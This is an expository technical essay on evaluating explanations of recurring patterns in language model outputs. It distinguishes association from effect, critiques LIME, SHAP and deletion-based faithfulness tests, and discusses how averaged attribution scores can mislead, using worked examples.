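# How to evaluate explanations of recurring patterns in language models

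## Explaining one output and explaining a pattern

Explanation methods for language models connect a model's output with something in its input or internal computation. Researchers use them to find errors, look for bias and help people decide when to rely on an answer. Some explanations cover a single output, while others cover a pattern across many outputs. For example, a customer asks a company's support assistant, which runs on a language model, for a refund and gets a two-line reply. One researcher reports that the word "refund" led to this reply. Another, who has read thousands of logged conversations, reports that requests that mention money get shorter answers. The first claim can be tested on that one request, but the second has to be tested on many requests because it describes a pattern.

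Most work has gone into explaining single outputs. *Towards Transparent AI* (Palikhe, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists 24 explanation methods for language models and marks 16 of them as purely local, meaning that they explain individual predictions. The result is usually a row of scores, which *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) writes as a = (a₁, …, aₙ), where aᵢ is the estimated importance of the i-th piece of the input to the prediction. Such scores are local attributions, whether they are for words or internal components. *Interpretability in the Era of Large Language Models* distinguishes instance-level explanation, which covers a single generation, from model-level explanation, which covers the whole model. The claim about money fits neither label well, because it covers many generations but far less than the whole model.

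Getting from one output to a pattern is harder than it looks. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop in which 13 philosophy graduate students used a tool for reading a model's intermediate states. Nine of the ten who finished found something potentially interesting in their own prompts. One participant, who was looking for gendered stereotypes, gave the model pairs such as "king: queen" and "actor: actress" followed by "pilot:", and saw "steward" rank high in the middle layers, but did not know how to "draw firm conclusions about general trends" from this result.

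### The parts of a model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Lincroft and colleagues note that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four tokens. A model uses the text so far to compute an output probability for every token in its vocabulary, which is the probability that the token comes next. Many explanations try to account for this probability. At each layer, the model holds a vector of numbers for each token, called an activation. An attention head is a component that updates the activation at one token with information from that token and the ones before it. The head gives each of these tokens a weight, and the weights add up to one. The grid of weights for a whole text is the head's attention pattern.

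Ablation means switching off a component, or replacing its activity, and rerunning the model to see how the output changes. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) gives two standard methods, setting the activation to zero and replacing it with a mean value. A mean has to be computed over some set of inputs, so using one raises the question of which inputs a claim is about.

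Single units in a network often respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to express the model's activations as combinations of a few directions from a very large set. Each direction is called a sparse autoencoder feature, and many have a readable meaning. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that many such features may be illusory or play no causal role. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, treats them as candidates that still need validation.

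Research on model internals also includes explanations of single outputs and explanations of patterns. A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that researchers claim carries out a task. Barez and colleagues report that researchers identify some circuits by tracing how a model reached its decision on one query. For others, researchers define a capability by a dataset of queries and look for a minimal set of components that recovers the model's performance on that dataset. Researchers are making a claim about a recurring pattern only when they use the dataset approach.

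### What a pattern explanation claims

A pattern explanation consists of a pattern, a scope, and a claimed relation between the pattern and the model's output. One can write the pattern as a test b(x) that gives 1 if the pattern is present in input x and 0 if it is absent. The scope D is the set or distribution of inputs over which the claim should hold. The output f(x) is a number measured from the model's behaviour, such as the length of the answer, the probability of a token, or 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer.

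Writing the test down forces people to settle cases that ordinary language leaves open, such as whether "is the upgrade worth it?" mentions money. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) express each pattern as a line of executable code, so that anyone who runs it on the same text gets the same result. The pattern may also lie inside the model. For example, b(x) could be "head 5 in layer 10 puts more than half its attention weight on the first token", though evaluating it requires running the model.

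"Requests that mention money get shorter answers" might then concern any of three quantities, each of them over inputs from D.

- Prevalence is P(b(x) = 1), the share of inputs that have the pattern.
- Association is E[f(x) | b(x) = 1] − E[f(x) | b(x) = 0], the average output with the pattern minus the average output without it.
- The pattern effect is E[f(x) − f(x′) | b(x) = 1], where x′ is x with the pattern removed and all else as equal as possible.

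For a pattern inside the model, f(x′) is the output on the same text after a suitable ablation. Removing a pattern everywhere in the scope changes the average output by the prevalence times the pattern effect. For example, if a wording shortens answers by 100 words but appears in one request in 10,000, removing it lengthens the average answer by a hundredth of a word.

A feature of the input can be associated with a model's output without affecting it. Imagine 1,000 support requests, half of which mention money, and let f(x) be 1 if the model's answer to request x is short and 0 if it is long. Suppose that mentions of money do not affect the model's answers, and that it tends to give short answers to short requests.

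| | Short answers when the request mentions money | Short answers when it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Brief requests | 320 of 400 (80%) | 80 of 100 (80%) |
| Long requests | 20 of 100 (20%) | 80 of 400 (20%) |
| All requests | 340 of 500 (68%) | 160 of 500 (32%) |

The association is 0.68 − 0.32 = 0.36, which most people would call large. The pattern effect is zero because removing the mention of money from a request, while keeping its length, doesn't change the answer. The whole gap arises because customers who mention money mostly write short requests. There can also be a real effect with no association. If mentioning money cut 20 words from an answer, but customers who mention money wrote the kind of long request that gets 20 extra words, the association would be zero.

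Which number to use depends on the purpose. An analyst can use the association to predict which customers will get short answers, but needs the effect to find out what the model responds to or to advise customers on how to phrase a request.

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, deliberately produced this divergence with a reward model, a model that grades answers as a stand-in for human preferences. They added typing errors to film reviews that began with a vowel. One such review scored −7.6. A rewrite that began with a consonant, and incidentally corrected the errors, scored −5.6. When they had the corrected text rewritten to begin with a vowel again, the score stayed at −5.6. Over the whole set, the association between an opening vowel and a low score grew as they added more errors, while their estimate of the effect, which compares rewritten reviews with each other, stayed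 near zero. They expected the true effect to be near zero but had no known value to check against, though it is hard to see why a reward model would grade first letters.

They call the pattern effect defined above the average treatment effect on the treated. They caution that adding an attribute to inputs that lack it can have a substantially different effect, so researchers should state which effect they mean. In practice, the x′ that researchers can make seldom perfectly matches the x′ in the formula, as the rewriting model's unrequested corrections suggest.

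Reading the activation of an internal component shows an association, while changing it gives evidence of an effect. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) applied both tests to GPT-4's descriptions of single neurons in the language model GPT-2 XL. Each description made a claim about many strings of text. The paper tested only the 0.6% of neurons that GPT-4 rated as well explained. When the descriptions predicted that a neuron would be active, they were right 64% of the time, and they identified only half of the cases in which the neurons were active. Intervening on the neurons produced no evidence that they were causal mediators of the concepts described. This does not prove that there was no effect, but the descriptions had already done poorly on the easier test of association.

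*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) makes the same distinction. Observations establish associations between behaviour and components. Interventions such as ablation support claims about how an edit affects behaviour over a set of prompts, measured, for example, by the average change in token probabilities. A pattern effect is a claim of this form, and it is only as general as the set of prompts used to measure it.

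### Faithful or merely convincing

A pattern explanation is usually a sentence in plain language, which makes it easy to believe. The claim about money has an obvious rationale (companies like to keep billing answers short), but that rationale would sound just as convincing if the claim were false. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning process. They argue that human judgement of an explanation measures only plausibility, since people who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

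An explanation can also be useful without being faithful to how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with these highlights, because sensible-looking ones would go with correct answers, but the highlights would not show how the model reached any answer. Sun therefore treats utility, meaning how much an explanation helps people with their own task, as separate from plausibility and faithfulness.

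The evidence is mixed on whether convincing explanations tend to be faithful. *ICE* (2026) compared agreement with human explanations against an intervention-based faithfulness score for three language models judging how two sentences relate, and found no correlation (absolute value below 0.04 in every case). *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) found a positive correlation between plausibility and faithfulness for free-text explanations written by models. However, GPT-4o rated the plausibility, the sample was small, and larger models generally wrote better explanations, so the correlation may reflect differences in model size more than a link between plausibility and faithfulness within a given model. Neither result justifies accepting an explanation of a pattern because it reads well.

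Jacovi and Goldberg also object to treating faithfulness as yes-or-no. An explanation simplifies, so a critic can always find an input on which it departs from the model. They prefer to measure degrees of faithfulness, including separately for different regions of the input space. This suits explanations of patterns, since one counterexample does not refute a claim about an average.

### From one input to a distribution

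Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, offer two measures that extend faithfulness from one input to a distribution of inputs. Their setup has a model that gives each input x a label f(x), an explainer that gives x an explanation e(x), and a distribution of inputs, which serves as the scope D.

Consistency at x is the probability that another input with the same explanation also gets the same label:

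Pr(f(x′) = f(x)), with x′ drawn from the inputs in D for which e(x′) = e(x).

Sufficiency at x widens the comparison to every input to which the explanation applies, even where the explainer would have pointed to something else:

Pr(f(x′) = f(x)), with x′ drawn from the inputs in D of which e(x) is true.

(Here x′ is another input, not an edited copy of x.) The global versions average these probabilities over all x in D. Suppose an explainer gives "contains the word refund" as its explanation for 50 requests, and 45 of them got short answers. For any of those 45, consistency is 0.9. Suppose also that the word occurs in 200 requests in total, of which 120 got short answers. Sufficiency is then only 0.6. The word is a much weaker guide to the answer in requests where the explainer didn't cite it, so someone who saw only the explainer's output would overrate the pattern.

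Both measures count agreement between labels without editing any input. If every request containing "refund" were brief, and every brief request got a short answer, the word would have a sufficiency of 1 even if it had no effect on the answer. High scores therefore show that an explanation is a reliable rule within the scope, but they don't show whether the model uses the word.

Dasgupta and colleagues tried the measures on a simple classifier of film reviews. An explainer that knew the model and highlighted its most heavily weighted word scored 0.69 for consistency and 0.71 for sufficiency. One that always highlighted the first word of the review scored lower, as one would hope, at 0.37 and 0.48. An explainer that highlighted the entire review scored 0 on both, although its true value was 1 by definition, because no two reviews were identical and so there were no repeated explanations to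 compare. They prove that the problem is general, since two explainers can give identical explanations on every finite sample while one has perfect consistency and sufficiency and the other has 0.5. We think this is their most important lesson for pattern explanations, because a detailed explanation of one input may be so specific to it that no amount of data can show whether it holds for any other.

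The scores also depend on the scope. In a census dataset split into two populations with different shares of high earners, a rule-based explainer called Anchors had the highest consistency in one population (0.934), and SHAP, which scores the variables of a single input, had the highest in the other (0.885). A ranking of explanation methods from one population may therefore not hold in another.

### Four questions

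To evaluate a pattern explanation, a reader can first ask whether it claims a prevalence, an association or an effect, and of what size. The reader can then ask which inputs the claim covers. "Requests" might mean one company's English-language tickets from last spring or anything that anyone might type, and evidence from those tickets provides little support for claims about other requests.

An explanation of a pattern is not yet a claim about the model unless some experimental result would count against it. For example, the claim that mentioning money shortens answers fails if researchers remove mentions of money from a fair sample of requests, change nothing else, and find that the answers do not get longer. Researchers can make this test stricter by planting a pattern in a model, so they know the right explanation in advance.

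The last thing to check is what the explanation was compared with. In the table above, the length of the request predicts short answers better than any mention of money does, so a method that reported mentions of money without testing length would have missed the simpler explanation. A comparison with LIME, SHAP or word deletion is less informative than it may seem, because these methods score the parts of one input, and averaging their scores over many inputs does not by itself produce claims about a pattern.

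## LIME, SHAP and word deletion as baselines

Researchers who propose a new explanation method usually compare it with well-known ones. For text, these tend to include word deletion, LIME and SHAP. All three change one input, rerun the model, and turn the differences in output into a score for each word.

### How the three methods score one input

Leave-one-out deletion is the simplest of these baselines. The researcher runs the model on the whole text, then again with each word deleted in turn, and records f(x) − f(x without word i) for each word. A text of 20 words takes 21 runs. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, applied a version of this to classifiers of film reviews, using the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label. Some scores were negative, meaning that the classifier did better without the word. One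 such word was "shame" in a favourable review, where it named a feeling that the film evokes.

Leave-one-out deletion only tests a word with all the others in place. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, deletes many words at once:

1. Choose a random set of words to keep and delete the rest.
2. Run the model on the remaining text and record the output.
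3. Repeat this many times, giving each shortened text a weight that falls with its distance from the original.
4. Fit a linear equation that predicts the outputs from the presence or absence of each word, using at most K words. A word's coefficient is its score.

The equation describes the model's behaviour near one input. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that globally important features may not be important locally, and vice versa.

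SHAP uses a rule from cooperative game theory, the Shapley value, which divides a joint payoff among players. In the version that Lundberg and Lee (2017) set out in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, the words are the players and the model's output is the payoff. Let v(S) be the output when only the words in S are present. In a text of n words, word i gets the score

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

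where the sum runs over all sets S that leave out word i. One gets the same number by adding the words one at a time in a random order, noting how much the output changes when word i arrives, and averaging over all orders. The scores add up to the difference between the output on the full text and the output with no words present. An exact calculation for 20 words needs about a million sets, so Lundberg and Lee estimate the scores with a weighted regression that differs from LIME's mainly in its weights.

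The scores depend on whether one removes a word by deleting it, replacing it with a neutral token, or averaging over the words that could appear in its place. Lundberg and Lee define v(S) as the model's average output over inputs that share the words in S, although in practice they often simplify this by treating the words as independent. Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey these choices in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* and conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

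### How deletion tests grade the scores

Nobody knows the true score of a word in a large model, so researchers test the scores indirectly by deleting the highest-ranked words and checking how the model's output changes. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark of seven English datasets, sets out two tests that later work often uses. Let r be the highlighted words and m(x) the probability that the model assigns to its original answer.

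- Comprehensiveness is m(x) − m(x without r). A high value means that the model became less confident once the highlighted words were gone.
- Sufficiency is m(x) − m(r alone). A low value means that the highlighted words alone were enough for the answer.

Suppose a model gives a review a 0.90 probability of being positive. Without the highlighted words the probability falls to 0.30, and with only those words it is 0.85. Comprehensiveness is then 0.60 and sufficiency 0.05, which are both good results. (Dasgupta and colleagues' measure of the same name is a different one, for which high is good.)

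For methods that score every word, DeYoung and colleagues test the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words and average the results. On film reviews, LIME had a comprehensiveness of 0.187 and a sufficiency of 0.093, compared with 0.058 and 0.330 for random scores. It also did well on most of the other datasets. This is partly expected, because LIME fits its scores to the model's outputs on texts with words deleted, and the tests also delete words. LIME's scores may still be right, but the tests put methods that find explanations in other ways at a disadvantage.

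### Two words that can replace each other

Imagine a model that answers "yes" if a prompt contains "please" or "kindly", and "no" otherwise. The scope is 100 prompts, of which 60 contain both words, 20 only "please" and 20 only "kindly", so the model answers "yes" to all of them. If we count "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0, and treat an absent word as a deleted one, the methods give these results.

| | Prompts with both words (60) | Only "please" (20) | Only "kindly" (20) | Average |
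|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out score of "please" | 0 | 1 | – | 20/80 = 0.25 |
| Shapley value of "please" | 0.5 | 1 | – | (60 × 0.5 + 20 × 1)/80 = 0.625 |
| Effect of removing both words | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100/100 = 1.0 |

When a prompt contains both "please" and "kindly", deleting "please" doesn't change the answer because "kindly" remains, so leave-one-out deletion gives "please" a score of 0. Its Shapley value is 0.5, because adding "please" changes the answer to "yes" only when it is added before "kindly", which happens in half of all orders. By symmetry, "kindly" gets the same scores. Removing the whole pattern changes all 100 answers.

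LIME's scores depend on how it weights the versions of a prompt. If the four versions of a two-word prompt (both words, either one, neither) count equally, each word scores 0.5, as with SHAP. If the full version gets weight 1, each one-word version 0.5 and the version with neither word 0.25, each word's score falls to 1/3, and the average over the 80 prompts falls to 0.5. Under Lundberg and Lee's own definition of an absent word, with averages taken over the 100 prompts, every word scores 0, because the average output is 1 whichever words are held fixed.

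None of these is a miscalculation. *The Struggles of Feature-Based Explanations* (2020) argues that even trivial models can have more than one correct set of scores. Shapley values share the credit among words, while other methods look for a minimal sufficient subset, a set of words that produces the answer on its own and contains no smaller set that does. A prompt with both words has two such subsets, {please} and {kindly}. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) gives a similar example, where "Tastes good" and "Tastes refreshing" are each enough for a prediction, and notes that many methods return only one subset. Someone who saw only {please} could easily conclude that "kindly" made no difference.

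The averages also depend on how people write. Suppose everyone starts using both words in every prompt. The model is unchanged and removing the pattern still changes every answer, but the leave-one-out average for "please" drops from 0.25 to 0, and the Shapley average drops to 0.5.

Li and colleagues measured the importance of each dimension of the vectors that represent words, and found that one, the 31st, dominated across almost all of their tasks. When they removed it and retrained the model, the 26th became dominant. Performance did not drop when they removed both and retrained. The 31st dimension's large score reflected how much the original trained model relied on it, but a retrained model could do without it.

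Adding up the Shapley values of the two words recovers the effect of 1.0 in each of the 100 prompts, while adding up their leave-one-out scores gives only 0.4 on average. But one has to know already that the two words belong together. A prompt of 20 words contains 190 pairs, and a score of 0.5 for each of two words doesn't show whether they can replace each other or each add half of the output independently.

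The sum of the two words' Shapley values also stops matching the effect of removing both words once other parts of the prompt matter. Suppose the model outputs "yes" only if the prompt has at least one of the two words and a question mark. In a prompt with all three, the question mark gets a Shapley value of 2/3 and the two words get 1/6 each. The words' values sum to 1/3, although removing both words still always changes the answer.

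### Why word scores are a poor yardstick for patterns

Measuring a pattern's effect means removing the whole pattern. A word's score instead reflects the effect of removing that word alone, either with the other words in place or averaged over many combinations of them. The two agree when the pattern is a single word whose influence doesn't depend on the other words. More natural perturbations don't remove the difference, because in the 60 prompts with both words, the model still answers "yes" however fluently "please" is replaced.

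Word-level methods also score individual words, while a recurring pattern can appear in many different wordings. Requests that mention money may contain "refund", "€30" or "what do I owe you?". These methods score each word in each request separately, and many of the words occur only once or twice in the data. Even with better replacement text, someone still has to notice that many of the high-scoring words concern money, and that "charge" belongs with them in one request but refers to a phone battery in another. Wang, Khosravi and Van den Broeck (2021) add, in *Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations*, that scores for single features cannot easily capture interactions within larger groups, such as two features that cancel each other's effects.

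Patterns of structure or relation are harder still, because no single word contains them. For example, a model might answer "yes" when the same name occurs twice in a prompt. Deleting either "Anna" from "Anna wrote to Anna" changes the answer, so both get high scores, as do both mentions of "Ben" in another prompt. These scores produce a list of names but don't show that the names have to match. If a model gives worse answers when the question comes before the document, deleting single words won't reveal this, because it never moves the question to the end. And if the pattern is the lack of a greeting, there is nothing to delete. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged the same limit for images, noting that the presence or absence of patches cannot explain a model that labels sepia-toned images as retro. Replacing words with others that keep the text fluent, instead of deleting them, doesn't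 help much, since the scores still belong to single words.

Deletion also produces inputs outside the scope of the claim. If the claim is about customers' requests, LIME might turn "Could you please send the invoice?" into "you the invoice", which no customer would write. The model's output may then change because the text is broken, not because a particular word is missing. Wang and colleagues point out that LIME and SHAP can produce improbable or even impossible inputs. Better perturbations can fix much of this problem. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) note that past evaluations typically removed words or replaced them with fixed values, and argue for testing explanations on counterfactual inputs that resemble the model's normal data.

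Finally, a deletion test cannot grade a method that returns no scores for words. Comprehensiveness requires a set of words r to remove, and an explanation such as "requests that mention money get shorter answers" does not specify one. A researcher could highlight the words that mention money in each request and test those, but the grade would then depend partly on the highlighting. For a claim such as "prompts of more than 200 words get vaguer answers", there is no sensible choice of r. Changing how the test removes words would not help, because the researcher would still have to specify which words to remove.

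### What better perturbations repair

Recent work has improved both the tests and the scores. *ICE*, a framework published in March 2026, changes the tests. It keeps the 20% of tokens that an explanation ranks highest and does one of two things to the rest. Deletion removes them. Retrieval infill replaces them with tokens from other texts in the dataset, so that the text keeps its length, and filters out tokens that would give away the label. It then calculates how much of the prediction survives:

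retained share = [s(kept) − s(empty)] / [s(full) − s(empty)]

where s is the model's score for its prediction. In the paper's example, a model gives 0.78 to "positive" for a review that calls a film gorgeous, witty and seductive, and 0.50 for an empty text. If one keeps only "gorgeous" and "seductive" and deletes the rest, the model gives 0.72, so the retained share is 0.22/0.28 = 0.79. With infill the model gives 0.61 and the share is 0.39. The test repeats this with 50 random sets of tokens of the same size, and the win rate is the percentage of these sets that the explanation beats. In the example the win rate is 92% with deletion and 68% with infill.

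The paper applied this to four English datasets and seven models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. It scored tokens either by attention weights or by gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in a token's representation. That makes 56 configurations for each way of perturbing the text.

The choice between deletion and infill sometimes changed whether explanations looked faithful. For attention scores on short texts, deletion gave the higher win rate in 14 of 21 comparisons, though the median gap was only 1.7 percentage points. On long film reviews, infill gave the higher rate for four of the seven models. Llama 3.2's win rate rose from 71.3% with deletion to 91.8% with infill, probably because deleting four-fifths of a long review badly damages it. The largest gap was on a task about how two sentences relate, where the same model's explanations had a win rate of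 86.4% with deletion but 42.6% with infill, which is worse than random. Deletion therefore tended to give higher rates on short texts and infill on long ones, but there were many exceptions.

In 18 of the 56 configurations with deletion, the explanations did worse than random sets of tokens, meaning that their win rate was below 50%. Fourteen of these used gradients and four used attention. Nine of the 18 had win rates between 45% and 50%, and some of those nine may be no worse than random, because the confidence intervals the paper reports for other configurations extend up to about five points either side. The clearest failures came from gradient scores that ranked words such as "a" above the adjectives in a review.

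*ICE* correctly describes such failures as invisible without random comparisons, but it was not the first to make them. DeYoung and colleagues reported results for random scores in 2019, and on one dataset attention weights did worse than random on sufficiency (0.583 against 0.487, where lower is better). *ICE* adds a significance test against many random sets of equal size. The test's value is clearest in a further comparison of 120 configurations, where the explanations consisted of reasoning steps. Older-style comprehensiveness scores disagreed with *ICE* in 53 of them, and in 49 of those only the older score was favourable, because removing almost any text lowered the model's confidence.

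The 56 configurations include neither LIME nor SHAP. A separate test on BERT, an older and smaller language model, included LIME, which ranked first of four methods on short film reviews and third on long ones. A baseline's ranking can therefore depend on the length of the texts.

*LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, January 2026) changes how LIME computes its scores. It still masks some of the words in each version of the input and fits a linear equation to the results. But where LIME deletes the masked words, *LIME-LLM* has a language model (Claude Sonnet 4.5) replace them with fluent text and leave the other words unchanged. The model writes 20 versions of each input, 10 meant to preserve the classifier's answer and 10 meant to change it.

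They tested the method on BERT classifiers with 50 texts from each of three datasets. Their main measure was ROC-AUC, the probability that a word people marked as important ranks above one they did not mark. A score of 0.5 is chance.

| | LIME | LIME-LLM | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.510 | 0.681 | 34% |
| Toxic language | 0.336 | 0.627 | 87% |
| Grammatical acceptability | 0.255 | 0.598 | 135% |

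The percentages look more impressive than the scores because the two largest gains start well below chance, and the final score for grammar is only about 0.1 above chance. Reversing LIME's ranking would have given 0.745 for grammar and 0.664 for toxic language, both better than LIME-LLM. Mihaila and colleagues attribute LIME's low scores to broken text, but LIME scored so far below chance that the treatment of positive and negative scores may also have played a part.

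The measure also tests whether explanations agree with people, so it assesses plausibility rather than faithfulness. Part of the gain may come from the language model's own predictions of which words matter, since the method deliberately masks words that are likely to be important, such as strong sentiment words. Fluency alone was not enough, as an earlier method that let a language model paraphrase freely scored only 0.439 on sentiment. Mihaila and colleagues attribute that score to paraphrases changing many things at once. They state that their own method guarantees neither global interpretability nor causal faithfulness.

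Fluent replacement can make the problem with "please" and "kindly" worse. In "Could you please send the invoice?", it may replace "please" with "kindly". The answer remains "yes", so "please" appears not to matter even though it was the only polite word in the prompt. Mihaila and colleagues forbid synonyms for important words in the versions meant to change the answer. This would help with this prompt, but not with one that contains both words when only one is masked.

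Some tests avoid all-or-nothing deletion by keeping each token with a probability equal to its score. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, point out that this favours methods with high average scores. A method whose scores average 0.6 keeps three times as many tokens as one averaging 0.2, and may look better for that reason alone. To correct this, they raise each method's scores to a power chosen so that all methods keep the same expected share of tokens. This makes comparisons between token-scoring methods fairer, but offers no way to include methods that don't score tokens.

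Wang and colleagues avoid artificial text by averaging a classifier's decisions over realistic inputs that share the highlighted features. But this can again confuse association with effect. If a word occurs mostly in short requests, the method would attribute the effect of their length to the word.

When words can replace each other, removing several at once works better than finding a more natural way to remove one. Li and colleagues trained a system to find the smallest set of words whose deletion changes a model's decision. If a prompt contains both "please" and "kindly", that set includes both. But the search returns a separate set for each prompt, and a researcher must be able to state a pattern before editing all of it out of many prompts.

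Word scores can help find recurring patterns. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on a classifier that separated messages about Christianity from messages about atheism with 94% accuracy, and found that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have no connection with either topic. In the training data, "Posting" appeared in 22% of the messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. LIME identified a suspicious word in one message, and counting that word across the whole dataset gave evidence of a pattern in the data. Measuring the word's effect on the classifier would still require removing it from many messages and counting how often the answer changed.

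## Averaging single-input scores over a dataset

Researchers usually average scores for single inputs to make a claim about many inputs. Let φⱼ(x) be the score of feature j on input x, where a feature may be a word, a table column or a model component. Two averages over N inputs are common.

- The signed mean is (1/N) Σᵢ φⱼ(xᵢ).
- The mean absolute value is (1/N) Σᵢ |φⱼ(xᵢ)|, which ignores whether the feature raised or lowered the output.

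The SHAP software package uses the mean absolute value by default. Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2021) interviewed ten machine-learning developers for *Summarize with Caution*. All ten said they used this average somewhere in their work, although they knew it could mislead.

### Opposite effects and rare features

Suppose a feature raises the output by 1 on half of the inputs and lowers it by 1 on the other half. Its signed mean is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0, and its mean absolute value is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1. The word "unpredictable" might behave like this in a review classifier, if it counts in favour of films and against cars. Its signed mean would then be 0, the same as for a word the classifier ignores. The mean absolute value shows that the word matters, but it would also be 1 if the word always raised the output by 1. The pattern effect is also a signed average, so it is zero here.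 A useful claim about this word needs a narrower scope, such as film reviews.

Taking absolute values also turns random error into apparent importance. LIME and most SHAP estimates rely on random samples, so a word with no effect gets a small positive score on some inputs and a small negative one on others. These errors tend to cancel in the signed mean but not in the mean absolute value. If they are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 0.1, the word's mean absolute score is about 0.08.

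Both averages also mix the size of an effect with how often it occurs. Suppose one feature appears in 2% of inputs and raises the output by 0.9 there, while another appears in 90% and raises it by 0.05. If each scores 0 where it is absent, their averages are 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.018 and 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.045. The second ranks higher, although the first has 18 times the effect where it occurs. The word with no effect would rank above both by mean absolute value if it appeared in every input.

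The 0.018 figure is how much the average output would fall without the feature. It is a poor guide for finding rare but serious faults, and some of the developers Okeson and colleagues interviewed complained about this.

### Dividing by prevalence

Dividing each average by the feature's prevalence gives the average over only the inputs that contain the feature. The two features then score 0.018/0.02 = 0.9 and 0.045/0.90 = 0.05, and the ranking reverses. This makes the effects comparable, but the scores no longer reflect how common each feature is, so a word that occurs once in 10,000 texts and scores 0.95 now ranks first.

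Van der Linden, Haned and Kanoulas (2019) describe this trade-off in *Global Aggregations of Local Explanations for Black Box models*. The original LIME paper proposed ranking words by the square root of the sum of their absolute scores, which favours words such as "the" because it assumes that frequent words matter more. Van der Linden et al. proposed averaging over a word's occurrences instead, and noted that this assumes the word has a similar effect each time. If a word has an effect of 0.9 in a tenth of the texts that contain it and none in the rest, the average is 0.09, which describes neither group.

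Mor, Belinkov and Kimelfeld (2023) show both rankings on real text in *Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations*. They used Anchors, which marks a word in a text as an anchor if the classifier usually makes the same decision when other words change. For genuine (non-spam) reviews of toys, ranking words by the square root of how often they were anchors gave a list that began "not", "but", "it", "the". Dividing by the number of occurrences gave "narrower", "tipping", "expanding", "mouths".

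The second list did worst when they removed the top 20 words and measured how far the classifier's confidence fell. The test's design partly explains this result, because a text that contains none of those words is left unchanged, and few texts contain "tipping". The test measures a word's prevalence times its effect, so a method that divides out prevalence scores lower.

Their own ranking, in the version they tested, is equivalent to this score:

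2 × (the word's share of all anchors) − (the word's share of all non-anchors)

If "the" made up 3% of anchors and 6% of non-anchors, it would score 0, while "broke", at 1% of anchors and 0.1% of non-anchors, would score 0.019. The resulting list for toy reviews included "disappointment", "broke" and "waste", but also kept "not", "but" and "it". The new list did about as well on the removal test as the list with "the", so that test could not show which list was more useful.

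Another test by Mor and colleagues comes closer to measuring a pattern effect. They wrote short sentences containing a top-ranked word, appended each sentence to every text of the opposite class, and repeated this with a similar word. Adding "I was a bit disappointed with this game's performance" lowered the classifier's accuracy by 32%, while the same sentence with "unsatisfied" instead of "disappointed" lowered it by 2%. They wrote the eight sentences by hand, so the test shows that some top-ranked words have large effects, but not whether the ranking as a whole is right.

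### An average of zero

*How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) proves that a model can still use a feature whose score is 0 on every input in the data. A mean absolute value of 0 is therefore not enough to rule a feature out.

The usual version of SHAP runs the model on mixtures of inputs, which take some feature values from one input and the rest from others. Many of these mixtures never occur in the data. With two features, the first feature's score is the average of two changes in the output, both of which depend on these mixtures. Bhattacharjee and colleagues constructed a function on data that lie in a ring and chose its values outside the ring so that the two changes cancel at every point in the ring. The function varies with the first feature, yet that feature's mean absolute SHAP value is 0.

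Their remedy is to shuffle each column of the data separately, compute the SHAP values on the shuffled data, and average those. They prove that a feature with a small average on the shuffled data has little impact on the prediction. Shuffling is easy to do with a table, but if the columns are word positions, it produces scrambled sentences, and the guarantee then covers the model's behaviour on text that nobody would write.

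### Different summaries of the same scores

Okeson and colleagues compared four ways to summarise one set of SHAP scores. They trained one model on US census data from 1994 to predict whether a person earned at least $50,000 a year, and another on a long-term health study to predict the risk of death. For each model they ranked the features by mean absolute value and by three other summaries:

- the range, which is the highest score minus the lowest;
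- the typical range, which is the 95th percentile minus the 5th;
- the share of people for whom the feature was among the three with the largest absolute scores.

Applied to the invented features above, most of these summaries give quite different pictures.

| | Mean absolute value | Average where present | Range | Typical range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 on half of inputs, −1 on the other half | 1 | 1 (absolute) | 2 | 2 |
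| 0.9 on 2% of inputs | 0.018 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 0.05 on 90% of inputs | 0.045 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Because the typical range is barely affected by outliers, it gives a score of 0 to a feature that matters a lot in only 2% of inputs.

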